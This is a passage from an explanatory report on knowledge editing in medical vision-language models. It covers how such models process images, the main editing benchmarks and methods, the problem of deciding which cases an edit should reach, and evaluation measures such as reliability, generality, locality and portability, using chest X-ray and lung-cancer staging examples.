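# Knowledge Editing in Medical Vision-Language Models

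## How a medical vision-language model works and why anyone would edit it

A medical vision-language model is a computer program that takes a medical image and a written question and produces a written answer. Asked whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the left lung, it may answer "No" when a radiologist reading the same X-ray does find fluid. The people responsible for the model then need a way to correct the error. Knowledge editing, or model editing, is a targeted change that makes a trained model give a different answer on one matter, without retraining it and, if the edit works, without changing its other answers. Researchers developed the idea for text-only models and began testing it on medical images in 2025.

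### From the X-ray to the answer

*Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026) describes most medical vision-language models as having three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers, a projector converts those numbers into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple and widely copied version of this design, the general-purpose model LLaVA.

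All three parts are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using stored numbers called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. A "7-billion-parameter" model has about seven billion weights. Editing is a research problem because whatever the model has learned about fluid around a lung, for example, is somewhere in those weights rather than in a table of medical facts that somebody could open and correct.

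The encoder starts by cutting the X-ray into small square patches. *Automatic Fine-grained Segmentation-assisted Report Generation* (2025) describes a system that uses a version of LLaVA to draft radiology reports. In that version, the image is 336 pixels on each side and each patch is 14, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder produces an embedding for each patch, which is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an input at some layer.

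A single number in an embedding means little by itself. What matters is the direction in which the whole list points, if one treats it as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how far two such arrows agree:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. LLaVA's encoder comes from an earlier system called CLIP. As Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal (2026) explain in *Multimodal AI in Healthcare*, CLIP's training raises the cosine similarity between an image and its caption and lowers it for every mismatched pair in the same batch, so the arrows for images and the words that describe them end up pointing in similar directions.

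In medical models, though, nearly all embeddings point in a similar direction. Zhu and colleagues ran 4,000 pairs of medical images and texts through three models and compared 1.5 million pairs of the resulting embeddings. The average cosine similarity was around 0.8, and no pair fell below zero. Even images as different as brain scans and chest X-rays have similar embeddings, so a change aimed at one can easily affect the other.

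Next comes the projector. In the original LLaVA it is a single grid of weights, W, and its work fits in one line:

H = W · Z

Here Z holds the patch embeddings from the encoder and H holds the converted ones, which are as long as the language model's word embeddings. In CXR-LLaVA, a chest X-ray model, each patch goes in as 1,024 numbers and comes out as 4,096, according to Razzaq and colleagues. A grid of that shape has about 4.2 million weights, compared with 7 billion in the language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a tutorial on these systems, calls the converted embeddings "visual words".

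The language model receives the visual words together with the question, which it handles as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own embedding. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

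For the X-ray, the answer may be one token long, and it depends on whether the model gives "No" a higher probability than "Yes". The image affects those probabilities, but so do the wording of the question and patterns the language model learned from text. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) cites recent studies in which medical models relied mainly on language and made too little use of visual features. An edit could therefore turn "No" into "Yes" without changing how the model represents the lung.

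### How training sets the weights

Developers set the network's weights by training it on examples. They give it an input with a known right answer, measure the error, and compute the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the error would change if each weight increased slightly. They then adjust each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error and repeat the process with more examples. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a network that has already been trained, usually with a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

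Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, by fine-tuning the general model in two stages. They first trained only the projector, using 600,000 biomedical images with captions. They then trained both the projector and the language model on conversations about 60,000 images, which GPT-4 had written from the captions and related text without access to the images. They kept the vision encoder fixed throughout, so the medical training changed how the model converts image features and generates text about them, but not how it extracts them.

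### The models available, and the ones researchers edit

Several medical models are available as of late 2026. *Sage-Med* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on its own 35-billion-parameter model, lists Google's MedGemma, Lingshu, Hulu-Med and ClinFusion among recent ones. It reports that existing medical models trailed general-purpose ones on 29 of 31 public benchmarks that combine images and text. The laboratory's own model averaged 58.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for the much larger Hulu-Med-235B. According to the report, no such system is yet in routine diagnostic use.

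Google Research's announcement of its *MedGemma* model family gives a rough indication of how often medical vision-language models are wrong. In an unblinded study, a US radiologist judged 81% of the chest X-ray reports from the 4-billion-parameter version accurate enough to lead to patient management similar to that based on the original reports.

Editing research has mostly worked with older and smaller models. Three medical ones recur:

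- LLaVA-Med, with about 7 billion parameters.
- HuatuoGPT-Vision, which comes in versions of 7 and 34 billion.
- BioMed-Qwen2-VL, an adaptation of the general model Qwen2-VL, with about 2 billion.

Two results reported "on LLaVA-Med" may concern different sets of weights. In *MedMKEB*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited a version whose language model is Vicuna, while Zhu and colleagues used a later release whose language model is Mistral.

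Availability explains much of this choice, because editing a model's weights requires a copy of them. *OpenMedQ* (2026) reports that most published medical vision-language models withhold their weights, their training data or both.

### Mistakes, changed knowledge and the trouble with retraining

People edit these models for two reasons. One is to correct a mistake discovered after deployment, like the missed fluid. Zhu and colleagues expect even well-trained models to make such mistakes, because in clinics they will encounter rare diseases, patients with several conditions at once, and images from scanners that were not available during development.

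The other reason is that medicine changes. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMedEdit*, point to new therapies, revised guidelines and fresh trial results, which widen the gap between current practice and what a model learned from its training data. This argument is strongest for decisions based on an image. A new guideline may change the follow-up for a small lung nodule, but the nodule looks the same on the scan. For questions about what an image shows, correcting the model's mistakes is the more natural reason to edit it.

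The obvious remedy in both cases is to add the right answer to the training data and train again. For a large model, this is out of proportion to the correction. The first medical training stage of *Sage-Med* alone used 83.8 million records. For a small model, the argument against retraining is weaker than the editing literature tends to suggest. Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-Med in under 15 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, or at most 120 processor-hours, which is hardly prohibitive for a company that sells medical software. Editing is still much faster. Zhu and colleagues timed four editing methods on LLaVA-Med with a single A100, and even the slowest needed less than a ten-thousandth of that processor time. The methods took between 2.8 and 19.9 seconds per edit.

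The better objections to retraining concern control. One corrected X-ray among 600,000 training images changes the weights very little, so the error may well remain after retraining. Retraining can also change answers that used to be right, so someone has to check the entire model again. An edit needs checking too, as later sections show. A hospital that did not build the model will also often lack the training data.

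Fine-tuning on only the corrected example changes the model too much. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) name two risks in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* The first is overfitting, where the model learns the particular example instead of the point behind it. The second is catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites older abilities. A model trained too hard to answer "Yes" on a single X-ray may start finding fluid around the lungs of healthy people. Editing methods are designed to make the correction without this damage.

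### The edit request

An editing method starts from an edit request: the image, the question and the desired answer that the edit is meant to install. Zhu and colleagues write it as e = (I, q, y*). For the X-ray it looks like this:

| Part | Symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Image | I | This patient's chest X-ray |
| Question | q | Is there fluid around the left lung? |
| Desired answer | y* | Yes |

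If f is the model and θ its weights, then f(I, q; θ) = "No" before the edit, and the method must produce an edited model for which f(I, q; θ′) = "Yes". Some methods change the weights. Others leave the original weights alone and add a separate component, such as a stored correction that takes effect only for similar inputs.

Whoever submits the request presumably wants the correction to apply to future patients with fluid in the same place and not to patients without fluid, but the three items in the request don't specify either. They also don't show which part of the model caused the error. The encoder may have lost a faint shadow at the base of the lung, or it may have preserved the shadow and the language model may have answered "No" anyway.

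### From editing text to editing medical images

Cheng and colleagues trace the idea of model editing to a 2020 paper by Sinitsin and co-workers. The methods that later research builds on followed in 2021 and 2022, all of them for text. A typical edit supplies a new name to complete the prompt "The president of the US is". Knowledge Editor (2021) trained a second network to predict the weight changes needed for each correction, and MEND (2022) did something similar by transforming the gradient. SERAC (2022) kept corrections in a separate memory and consulted it for relevant questions. ROME (2022) located where a language model stores a particular fact and rewrote the weights there, one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, could write many at once.

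In 2023, Cheng and colleagues built MMEdit, the first benchmark for editing models that take both images and text. Its images are everyday photographs. In their opening example, a model calls a barrier a "ladder", and the edit should change its answer to "barrier". They collected questions and captions that an existing model, BLIP-2, handled poorly, which gave them 2,093 test edits for question answering and 1,000 for captioning. To check whether a correction carried over to other pictures, they used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to produce new versions of the originals.

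They also tried editing different parts of the model. When they applied MEND to BLIP-2's language module, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.4% of the time, compared with 65.2% when they applied it to the vision module. They likened a fault in the language module to a slip of the tongue that makes a person name a colour wrongly, and a fault in the vision module to colour blindness. Their results suggest that the language fault is much easier to repair. This is a problem for medicine, where many of the errors that matter may begin with the image.

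Medical editing research remained limited to text for two more years. The first editing benchmarks with medical images, both from China, appeared in August 2025. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, released MedMKEB, and Wen and colleagues, most of them in Nanjing, released MultiMedEdit. Each team presented its benchmark as the first of its kind. Both teams made their edit requests from existing collections of medical images with questions and answers, so the "mistakes" in these tests come from benchmark questions, not from errors that clinicians reported in practice.

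## What counts as a fact in a vision-language model

Each edit request in these benchmarks replaces one answer about one image. But a model may need two separate pieces of knowledge to reach that answer, and either can be wrong. *MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for editing general-purpose models, bases its definition of a fact on the distinction between the two.

### Image-entity bindings and relational facts

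Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that is shown a photograph of the footballer Lionel Messi and asked which club the person in it plays for. The model answers "Liverpool", but the right answer is Inter Miami. It may have mistaken Messi for Alexis Mac Allister, who does play for Liverpool, an error they call "misrecognition". Or it may have recognised Messi but learned the wrong club, which they call "misreading". The second term is awkward in radiology, where misreading a scan usually means failing to recognise what it shows.

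The link from the photograph to Messi is an image-entity binding, written (i, e) for an image i and an entity e. The link from Messi to his club is a relational fact, written (s, r, o) for a subject, a relation and an object. A question about the club of the person in the picture needs both, joined where the entity in the image is also the subject of the fact:

(i, e) joined with (s, r, o), where e = s, gives (i, r, o)

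The result, (i, r, o), links the photograph directly to the club and leaves Messi out. Zhang and colleagues note that most items in many image-text datasets have this form. But edit requests often concern only the binding. Two of the three earlier editing benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues compare with their own change only the name a model gives to what an image shows.

MC-MKE has three types of edit. The first changes the binding, so that the model gives the person in the photograph a different name. The second changes the relational fact through a text question, paired with a plain black image because these models take an image as input. Zhang and colleagues also tried white images and random noise, but the choice hardly mattered, with accuracy staying between 94.7% and 96.5%. The third changes only the end result, (i, r, o), which is ambiguous because an editor could make the model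 answer "Inter Miami" either by correcting the name it gives the person in the photograph or by changing the club of whichever player it identifies. The benchmark therefore supplies an explanation with each of these edits, indicating that the relational fact is the part to change.

Without that information, an edit can fix an answer but not the error that caused it. Suppose the model mistakes Messi for Mac Allister in a photograph, and the edit teaches it that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami. The model now gives the right club for the man in the photograph, but it still misidentifies him and is now also wrong about Mac Allister's club.

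Zhang and colleagues test for this with a measure they call consistency. After an edit that makes the model call Messi "Mac Allister", for example, the model should also say that the person in the photograph plays for Liverpool. They tested InstructBLIP, a general-purpose model with a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they fine-tuned the last layer of its language model, InstructBLIP gave the new name 98.5% of the time but the matching relational answer only 9.1% of the time. Fine-tuning the module between the vision encoder and the language model raised the second figure to 38.1%, but both procedures changed almost all of the model's unrelated answers. These edits replaced correct names with wrong ones, because the researchers kept only facts that the models already got right. The figures are therefore better evidence that one link can change without the other than of how well an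 editor could repair a real mistake.

### What an image, a question and an answer leave out

In MedMKEB, Xu and colleagues use a simpler unit. They represent a piece of medical knowledge as an image, a question about it and an answer, ⟨i, x, a⟩, without a separate entity or relation. An edit replaces the answer a with a new one, aₑ.

This has an advantage in medicine, because much of what a clinician reads from an image is not the name of a thing. Disease diagnosis accounts for 57.1% of MedMKEB's questions, but others are about what a surgeon is doing (7.4%) or how severe a condition is (6.6%). Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *MMKE-Bench* against using subject-relation-object triplets in general-purpose editing. A referee's gesture, for instance, has a form, a meaning and consequences for the match, so they store it as an image with a free-text description. Chest X-rays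 add a further difficulty because they often show several findings at once, whereas the Messi example has one entity per picture.

The disadvantage is that the same three items can describe different errors. If the question is "How should this patient's disease be treated?", the unit does not record which disease the model identified, so a wrong answer could come from the wrong disease or from the wrong treatment for the right disease.

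Even an edit to the answer to "What disease is this?" is ambiguous. Xu and colleagues create their edits by replacing the right answer with the most similar wrong option. Suppose an image shows disease A and the edit changes the answer to disease B. This could mean that the image shows B, or that the disease once called A is now called B. In the first case the model should recommend B's treatment, and in the second it should keep A's. The benchmark's follow-on questions use a medical knowledge graph to ask about B's treatments, symptoms or complications, which fits the first interpretation. But another test expects the answer B for other images of A, which looks more like renaming the disease. Treatment appears only in the follow-on questions, so the benchmark never directly edits a fact about treatment.

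Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, object to this kind of relabelling. If an edit makes a model label the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, as an "oboe", it is no longer clear how the model should label a real oboe. They avoid the problem by editing only things the model fails to recognise, so the new answer is always true.

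### Individuals and kinds

The nadaswaram also differs from Messi in being a kind of thing rather than an individual, and this difference matters for medicine. Photographs of Messi vary in angle, lighting and clothing, but they all show the same man. A model that has learned what a nadaswaram is should recognise instruments of different makes that it has never seen. Nikandrou and colleagues contrast this with an edit about the Golden Gate Bridge, where a good test is a photograph of the same bridge from another viewpoint.

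They also measured how much harder this makes the task by comparing each image used for an edit with the image used to test whether the edit carried over. The average cosine similarity between the image embeddings was 0.756 for their collection of cultural objects and practices, compared with 0.853 and 0.845 for two benchmarks built around individual entities, one of them MMKE-Bench. A test image of the same kind therefore tends to look less like the original than a test image of the same individual does.

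A model can also learn to name an object in one image without learning to recognize the same kind of object in others. When Nikandrou and colleagues fine-tuned the connecting module of Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters, the model correctly named the object in the image used for the edit 98.5% of the time, but named the same kind of object in a different image only 25.1% of the time.

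Most facts that matter in medicine are about kinds of things, such as diseases, rather than individual people or objects. Thousands of patients have a collapsed lung, each with a different body and often imaged on a different scanner. Zhu and colleagues therefore say that an edit which repairs only the edited image "is of limited clinical value", and they test edits on images from other patients with the same finding in the same part of the body. Benchmarks built on named people and landmarks may thus overstate how well an edit about a disease would carry over to other patients.

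A model can know about a kind of thing from text and still fail to recognise it in an image. When Nikandrou and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) the names of cultural concepts, it could describe 90.5% of them, but it scored only 44.6% on recognising them in images. Across 11 models, the ability to describe a concept only weakly predicted the ability to recognise it, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.37. A medical model might likewise describe collapsed lungs very well but miss one on an X-ray, and correcting its description would not help.

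### Four corrections that look alike

The following requests all have the form that a typical editing method accepts. The repairs they call for are quite different.

| Image | Question | Model's answer | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray with a skin fold | Is there a collapsed lung? | Yes | No |
| CT scan of early lung cancer | How do doctors treat this? | Surgery alone | Surgery, with drug treatment in some cases |
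| CT scan of lung cancer that has reached nearby lymph nodes | Which N category is this? | N2 | N2a |
| One patient's X-ray from Tuesday | Is there fluid around the left lung? | Yes | No |

When a patient lies against the X-ray detector, a fold of skin on the back can leave a line that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung. Radiologists look for blood vessels, which continue past a skin fold but not past the edge of a collapsed lung. A model that confuses the two has the wrong image-entity binding, though everything it has learned from text about collapsed lungs, including how to treat them, may be correct.

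The only false statement here is that this particular image shows a collapsed lung. To correct the mistake, the model needs to learn to tell the line of a skin fold from that of a collapsed lung, so "editing a fact" describes the repair poorly. The request does little to teach this distinction, because the desired answer, "No", doesn't mention a skin fold. An edit could satisfy the request by making "No" more likely whenever someone asks about a collapsed lung, and the model would then miss real ones. Changing the answer to "skin fold" might not be enough either, since Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* that edited models often still recognised the old entity and merely attached the new name to it.

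When a model recognises a cancer but gives an outdated treatment for it, the fault is in a relational fact. *Implementation of the 9th TNM for lung cancer* (Argentieri, Valsecchi and colleagues, 2025) describes how treatment has changed. Until a few years ago, surgery was mainly for early tumours, while chemotherapy and radiotherapy were for more advanced ones. Doctors now also use drugs that act throughout the body in some early cases, and local treatments in some advanced ones.

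Of the four corrections, this one fits the phrase "editing a fact" best. The new fact is about the disease, so an editor could state it in words, without an image, and it should apply to every scan that shows the disease and to questions without a scan. But lung cancer has no single treatment in the way that a footballer has a single club. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, find the same problem in a standard text-editing dataset, which gives "actor" as the one right answer for Tom Hanks's profession, although a Google search lists 13. The right treatment depends on the cancer's stage and the patient, so a usable correction has to include those conditions.

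Doctors describe the spread of lung cancer with three letters: T for the tumour, N for nearby lymph nodes and M for distant spread. The International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer developed the ninth edition of this system, which took effect on 1 January 2025 (Chakrabarty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025, *Imaging patterns and recommendations for diagnosis, staging, and management of lung cancer*). In the eighth edition, N2 meant that the cancer had reached lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, on the same side as the tumour or just below where the windpipe divides. The ninth edition splits N2 into N2a, for cancer in one station (a numbered region on a standard map of the lymph nodes), and N2b, for cancer in several.

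The combination of letters determines the overall stage. For cancer without distant spread, the split has these effects:

| Tumour category | Stage with N2, eighth edition | Stage with N2a, ninth edition | Stage with N2b, ninth edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | IIIA | IIB | IIIA |
| T2 | IIIA | IIIA | IIIB |
| T3 | IIIB | IIIA | IIIB |
| T4 | IIIB | IIIB | IIIB |

Argentieri and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old man with a 3-centimetre tumour and enlarged nodes at one station. The same scan puts his cancer at stage IIIA under the eighth edition of the TNM staging system and at stage IIB under the ninth. The difference can affect treatment. According to the 2026 review *Contemporary Lung Cancer Nodal Staging and Therapeutic Decision-Making*, surgeons may more often be able to completely remove single-station (N2a) disease than disease at several stations.

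The answer "N2" for this man was correct in December 2024, and a model that gives it now has not misrecognised anything. The categories changed because a professional body decided to change them. *Optimizing Systematic Endoscopic Lymph Node Staging in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, another 2026 review, notes an earlier change, in which the fourth edition divided a broader N2 into N2 and N3.

Editing a fact is only part of this repair. The new rule is a relational fact that an editor can state in a sentence, but replacing "N2" with "N2a" everywhere would be right for this man and wrong for a patient with cancer at two stations. The model has to count the affected stations on each scan, which the old category did not require. The rule may be enough if the model can already count them; otherwise, it needs training in that visual skill. Some of the necessary information may not be in the scan,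 since CT alone detects only about 61% of cases in which cancer has reached the lymph nodes. Argentieri and colleagues advise confirming suspicious nodes with a tissue sample where possible. The edit also needs a date, because "N2" remains the correct reading of a report written under the eighth edition.

By contrast, the ninth edition moved T1 N1 cancer from stage IIB to stage IIA without changing the definition of T1 or N1. This is a simple relational edit that replaces one object (stage IIB) with another (stage IIA) and doesn't require anyone to look at the scan again.

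Some facts are about one patient on one day. Suppose the model reports fluid around a patient's left lung on Tuesday, and the clinician corrects it because an ultrasound showed none. If the X-ray was ambiguous, neither the model's general link between shadows on an X-ray and fluid nor its medical knowledge needs to change. The error concerns only this patient's condition, which may be different by Friday.

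Changing the model's weights would be the wrong repair, because the same weights serve every other patient. The correction belongs in the patient's record, which the model can receive along with the next question. Du and colleagues include somewhat similar personal facts in MMKE-Bench, such as details about a user's pet, but class them as inserting new knowledge rather than editing existing knowledge. Zhu and colleagues test whether an edit made on an earlier image causes errors on the same patient's follow-up image. If the Tuesday X-ray clearly showed no fluid, however, the model also misrecognised the image, and the clinician has found the same type of error as with the skin fold, although the edit request would look the same in either case.

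### Whether a model has beliefs to edit

Hase and colleagues question whether it makes sense to say that a model knows a fact or gets one wrong, as this report has done so far. They write about text-only language models, but their argument applies equally to the language model inside a medical vision-language system.

In practice, an edit changes a model's output for one prompt, but researchers want the model to take in a new fact and keep the rest of its knowledge consistent with it. Philosophers call this belief revision, and they have worked for decades on how a rational agent should do it without agreeing on a complete theory. Researchers who adopt this goal for a model face the same unsolved problems.

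Belief revision also requires something that has beliefs, and a language model may not have any. It learned from text by many authors who disagreed with one another. On one view, it simulates whichever kind of author the prompt suggests, so it has no single set of beliefs. A medical model might then give an old textbook's answer to one wording of a question and a recent guideline's answer to another, and an edit might change only one of them. On another view, the model is more like a database, which stores whatever people put into it, consistent or not. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that later training pushes models towards truthful and consistent answers, but they say nobody knows by how much.

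Even if a model does have beliefs, an editor has to know which others should change along with the edited one, and this is often unclear. Someone who learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots still doesn't know whether both are American, both Canadian or both something else. Correcting "collapsed lung" to "no collapsed lung" also rules out one explanation for the line on the X-ray without choosing among the rest. It is even harder to know how probabilities should change. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. An edit request also omits its source and evidence. A clinician's "No" might come from rereading the X-ray or from an ultrasound, and only the rereading suggests that the model should read similar X-rays differently.

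Finally, the editing method has to produce these further changes. Most methods adjust the weights until the desired words become likely, which closely resembles ordinary training on text. That training uses a fixed set of documents and never requires a model to revise what it has learned, so there is little reason to expect a few more steps of it to produce a rational revision. As contrary evidence, Hase and colleagues mention that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during fine-tuning.

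To measure the problem, they built an artificial world in which the right consequences of an edit could be calculated. They trained a small language model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about people and places in which some facts made others more likely. A person's school, for instance, affected their probable occupation:

p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person)

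The sum runs over all the schools the person might have attended. If an edit changes the school, the formula gives the new probability of each occupation. The edited model learned the new school every time. When the most probable answer to the dependent question should also have changed, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time.

This failure comes from a very small model and a single editing method, and Hase and colleagues say a larger model might do better. They could run the experiment only because they had written the dependencies themselves. Nobody has a comparable formula for how correcting a model's answer about one chest X-ray should change its answers about others.

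The natural reply is that an edit can be judged by behaviour alone, which is how Zhu and colleagues define success. The edited model should give the desired answer, keep its other correct answers, and correct the same mistake in clinically equivalent cases. None of this requires the model to believe anything. Hase and colleagues consider editing necessary and would not reject it on philosophical grounds. They disagree with Pinter and Elhadad, who had argued that researchers should stop treating language models as editable stores of knowledge and look at alternatives such as updating the documents a model consults.

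The reply answers the doubt about whether models have beliefs well. It can also deal with the false edit about Mac Allister if someone asks the model which club he plays for. But it depends on asking the right questions and testing the right kind of edit. Hase and colleagues point out that almost all editing tests turn true answers into false ones, as MedMKEB does, and that earlier research found this easier than correcting a model's real mistakes.

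When an edit is judged by the model's behaviour, someone must also decide which other answers should change. The published rules settle much of this for the new staging categories, but for the skin fold, a radiologist would have to choose the X-rays on which the model should now say "No" and those on which it must still say "Yes".

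## Which cases an edit should reach

A radiologist who chooses which cases an edit should reach is defining the edit scope, the set of inputs whose answers should change. Answers to all other inputs should stay the same. Benchmarks test an edited model on inputs inside and outside the scope, so their scores depend on how the benchmark's creators defined it.

### Defining the scope

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define an edit's scope as the inputs whose true answer the edit affects. In their example, an edit changes a text model's answer about who the UK's prime minister is to Boris Johnson. The scope includes rewordings of that question, as well as "Where is Boris Johnson the prime minister?" and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK prime minister". Inputs like the last two, which take some reasoning to answer, are "hard in-scope" examples.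 A "hard out-of-scope" example resembles the edit but should keep its old answer. For instance, after an edit about one warship's class, the model should still give its old answer about another ship's class.

This definition works well when the world has changed, as with a new prime minister or a new staging category. It works less well when the model has made a mistake. The fluid around the patient's lung was there all along, so correcting the model changes no true answer. The natural scope of such a correction is every input on which the model makes the same mistake, and one X-ray can't show which inputs those are. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous". They therefore supply examples from inside and outside the scope for each edit, so whoever chooses the examples decides the scope.

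Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, put the goal into a formula, which Wen and colleagues later adopted for medical images. In the notation used earlier, with θ′ for the edited weights:

f(x; θ′) = y* if x is in scope

f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ) if x is out of scope

The first line is too simple because it gives every in-scope input the same answer. An edit that changes the answer to "Is there fluid around the left lung?" to "Yes" should also change the answer to "Is this X-ray normal?" to "No". Researchers therefore measure such consequences separately.

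### The four measures

Each measure below is an average over many test cases. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false.

**Reliability** is how often the edited model gives the desired answer to the edited question itself:

reliability = average of 1{ f(I, q; θ′) = y* }

For the X-ray, the model passes if it now answers "Yes" to the original question about the original image, so a model that answers "Yes" to everything would also pass.

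**Generality** is how far the correction carries over to other wordings (q′) and other images of the same thing (I′):

text generality = average of 1{ f(I, q′; θ′) = y* }

image generality = average of 1{ f(I′, q; θ′) = y* }

A new wording might be "Is a left pleural effusion present?", which uses the medical name for fluid around the lung. A new image might be another patient's X-ray with fluid in the same place. In MMEdit, Cheng and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which compares the answer to the new wording with the edited model's answer to the original question. A failed edit therefore counts as a success if the model answers "No" to both.

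**Locality** is how far answers outside the edit scope survive the edit. For an out-of-scope input x, the usual formula is:

locality = average of 1{ f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ) }

An edit should not change the model's answers about unrelated cases, such as whether another X-ray shows a broken rib. Text locality measures this on questions without an image, and image locality on questions with one.

**Portability** is whether the model can reason onward from the edited fact to its consequences. It uses a follow-on question qₚ, which has its own right answer aₚ:

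portability = average of 1{ f(I, qₚ; θ′) = aₚ }

After the X-ray edit, someone might ask how a doctor could treat the abnormality in the image. The model should mention draining the fluid.

Yao and colleagues introduced portability for text models, and *VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) extended it to vision-language models. *VLKEB* draws on a knowledge graph, a database of named things and the relations between them, which in this case also includes photographs. One example edits a model to recognise a photograph of Messi as Cristiano Ronaldo. The edited model should then say that the man in the photograph plays in Saudi Arabia, not the United States. The benchmark has 8,174 edits and 4,819 portability questions, which require one to four linked facts. It also replaces MMEdit's computer-generated test images with real photographs, paired by similarity and checked by hand.

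Their results show why a portability score is hard to interpret on its own. Unedited models already averaged 36.8%, because the wording of a question can suggest its answer. A model can likewise answer "How could a doctor drain the fluid around this lung?" without using the X-ray. A score can also rise for the wrong reason. When Huang and colleagues supplied the follow-on fact as a second edit, portability improved for every method they tried, but SERAC, which stores corrections in a memory, often retrieved the second edit and ignored the first.

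Xu and colleagues include 2,688 portability questions in MedMKEB and add a fifth measure, robustness. Robustness is measured in the same way as generality, except that the new wording contains something misleading, such as a false appeal to authority or irrelevant clinical details. Zhu and colleagues also add true but irrelevant clinical text to some questions, but they count the results as text generality.

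### Two definitions of locality

Under the usual formula, which MedMKEB follows, any departure from the old answer is a loss, even if the old answer was wrong. Zhu and colleagues count only right answers that turn wrong in their benchmark, M3Bench. They call the proportion the flip rate, and the corresponding figure for repairs is the fix rate:

flip rate = (right answers that turn wrong) / (answers that were right before)

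fix rate = (wrong answers that turn right) / (answers that were wrong before)

M3Bench reports locality as 1 minus the flip rate and generality as the fix rate.

Suppose a model answers fifteen questions, ten of them correctly. After an edit, its answers look like this:

| Before the edit | After the edit | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 |
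| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 3 |

Ten of the fifteen answers are unchanged, so locality by MedMKEB's measure is 10/15, or 66.7%. By M3Bench's measures, the flip rate is 3/10, so locality is 70%, and the fix rate is 2/5, or 40%. If the last three answers had changed to different wrong ones, MedMKEB's locality would have dropped to 7/15, or 46.7%, while M3Bench's locality and fix rate would have stayed the same.

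M3Bench usually takes its flips from questions outside the scope and its fixes from questions inside it. When it tests a disease on a different type of scan, it splits a single set of questions, as in the table.

The M3Bench definition is closer to what a clinic cares about, because it doesn't penalise an edit for accidentally correcting something else. But it misses changes from one wrong answer to another, which can seriously affect a patient, for instance if a model that used to mistake a cancer for an infection now calls the scan normal. Also, on yes-or-no questions, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, so an edit that made the model say "Yes" whenever someone asked about fluid would correct every missed case and have a fix rate of 100%. The problem would show up only in the flip rate on patients without fluid.

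MedMKEB's definition has the practical advantage that evaluators don't need to know the right answers. It is also useful for warning users about changes, because a hospital that has already checked a model would presumably want to know about every answer that changed, including the improvements.

Neither definition registers a loss of confidence that stops short of changing the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, use a third measure that does. It compares the probabilities the model gives to possible next words before and after the edit:

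locality = average of exp(−KL(p after ‖ p before))

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "No" on a healthy patient's X-ray from 95% to 55% and raises the probability of "Yes" from 5% to 45%. The model still answers "No", so there is no damage under either of the other definitions, but the KL divergence is about 0.69 and the score is about 0.50.

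In locality tests, the choice of questions can matter more than the choice of formula. Wen and colleagues use general-knowledge questions and everyday photographs, which a medical edit is unlikely to affect. Xu and colleagues use medical questions and images unrelated to the edit. Huang and colleagues made their image test harder by choosing pictures and questions that resembled the edited ones. SERAC preserved between 99.8% and 100% of answers to unrelated text questions, but no more than 4.5% of answers about the similar images.

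### Hard cases

SERAC uses a small classifier to decide whether a new question falls within the scope of a stored correction. The collapse occurred because the version that Huang and colleagues tested read only the text. Their questions about similar images were worded much like the edited ones, so the classifier treated them as in scope. Medical questions are especially prone to this problem because clinicians reuse the same wording for many patients. In M3Bench, the question "Which part of the body does this image belong to?" appears with 351 images.

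After the edit that corrects "No" to "Yes" for fluid around the left lung, the model might receive any of these inputs:

| New image | Question | Right answer | Should the edit change the model's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient with fluid in the same place | Is there fluid around the left lung? | Yes | Yes, if the model misses it |
| Another patient without fluid | Is there fluid around the left lung? | No | No |
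| An MRI scan that shows the fluid | Is there fluid around the left lung? | Yes | Debatable, if the model misses it |
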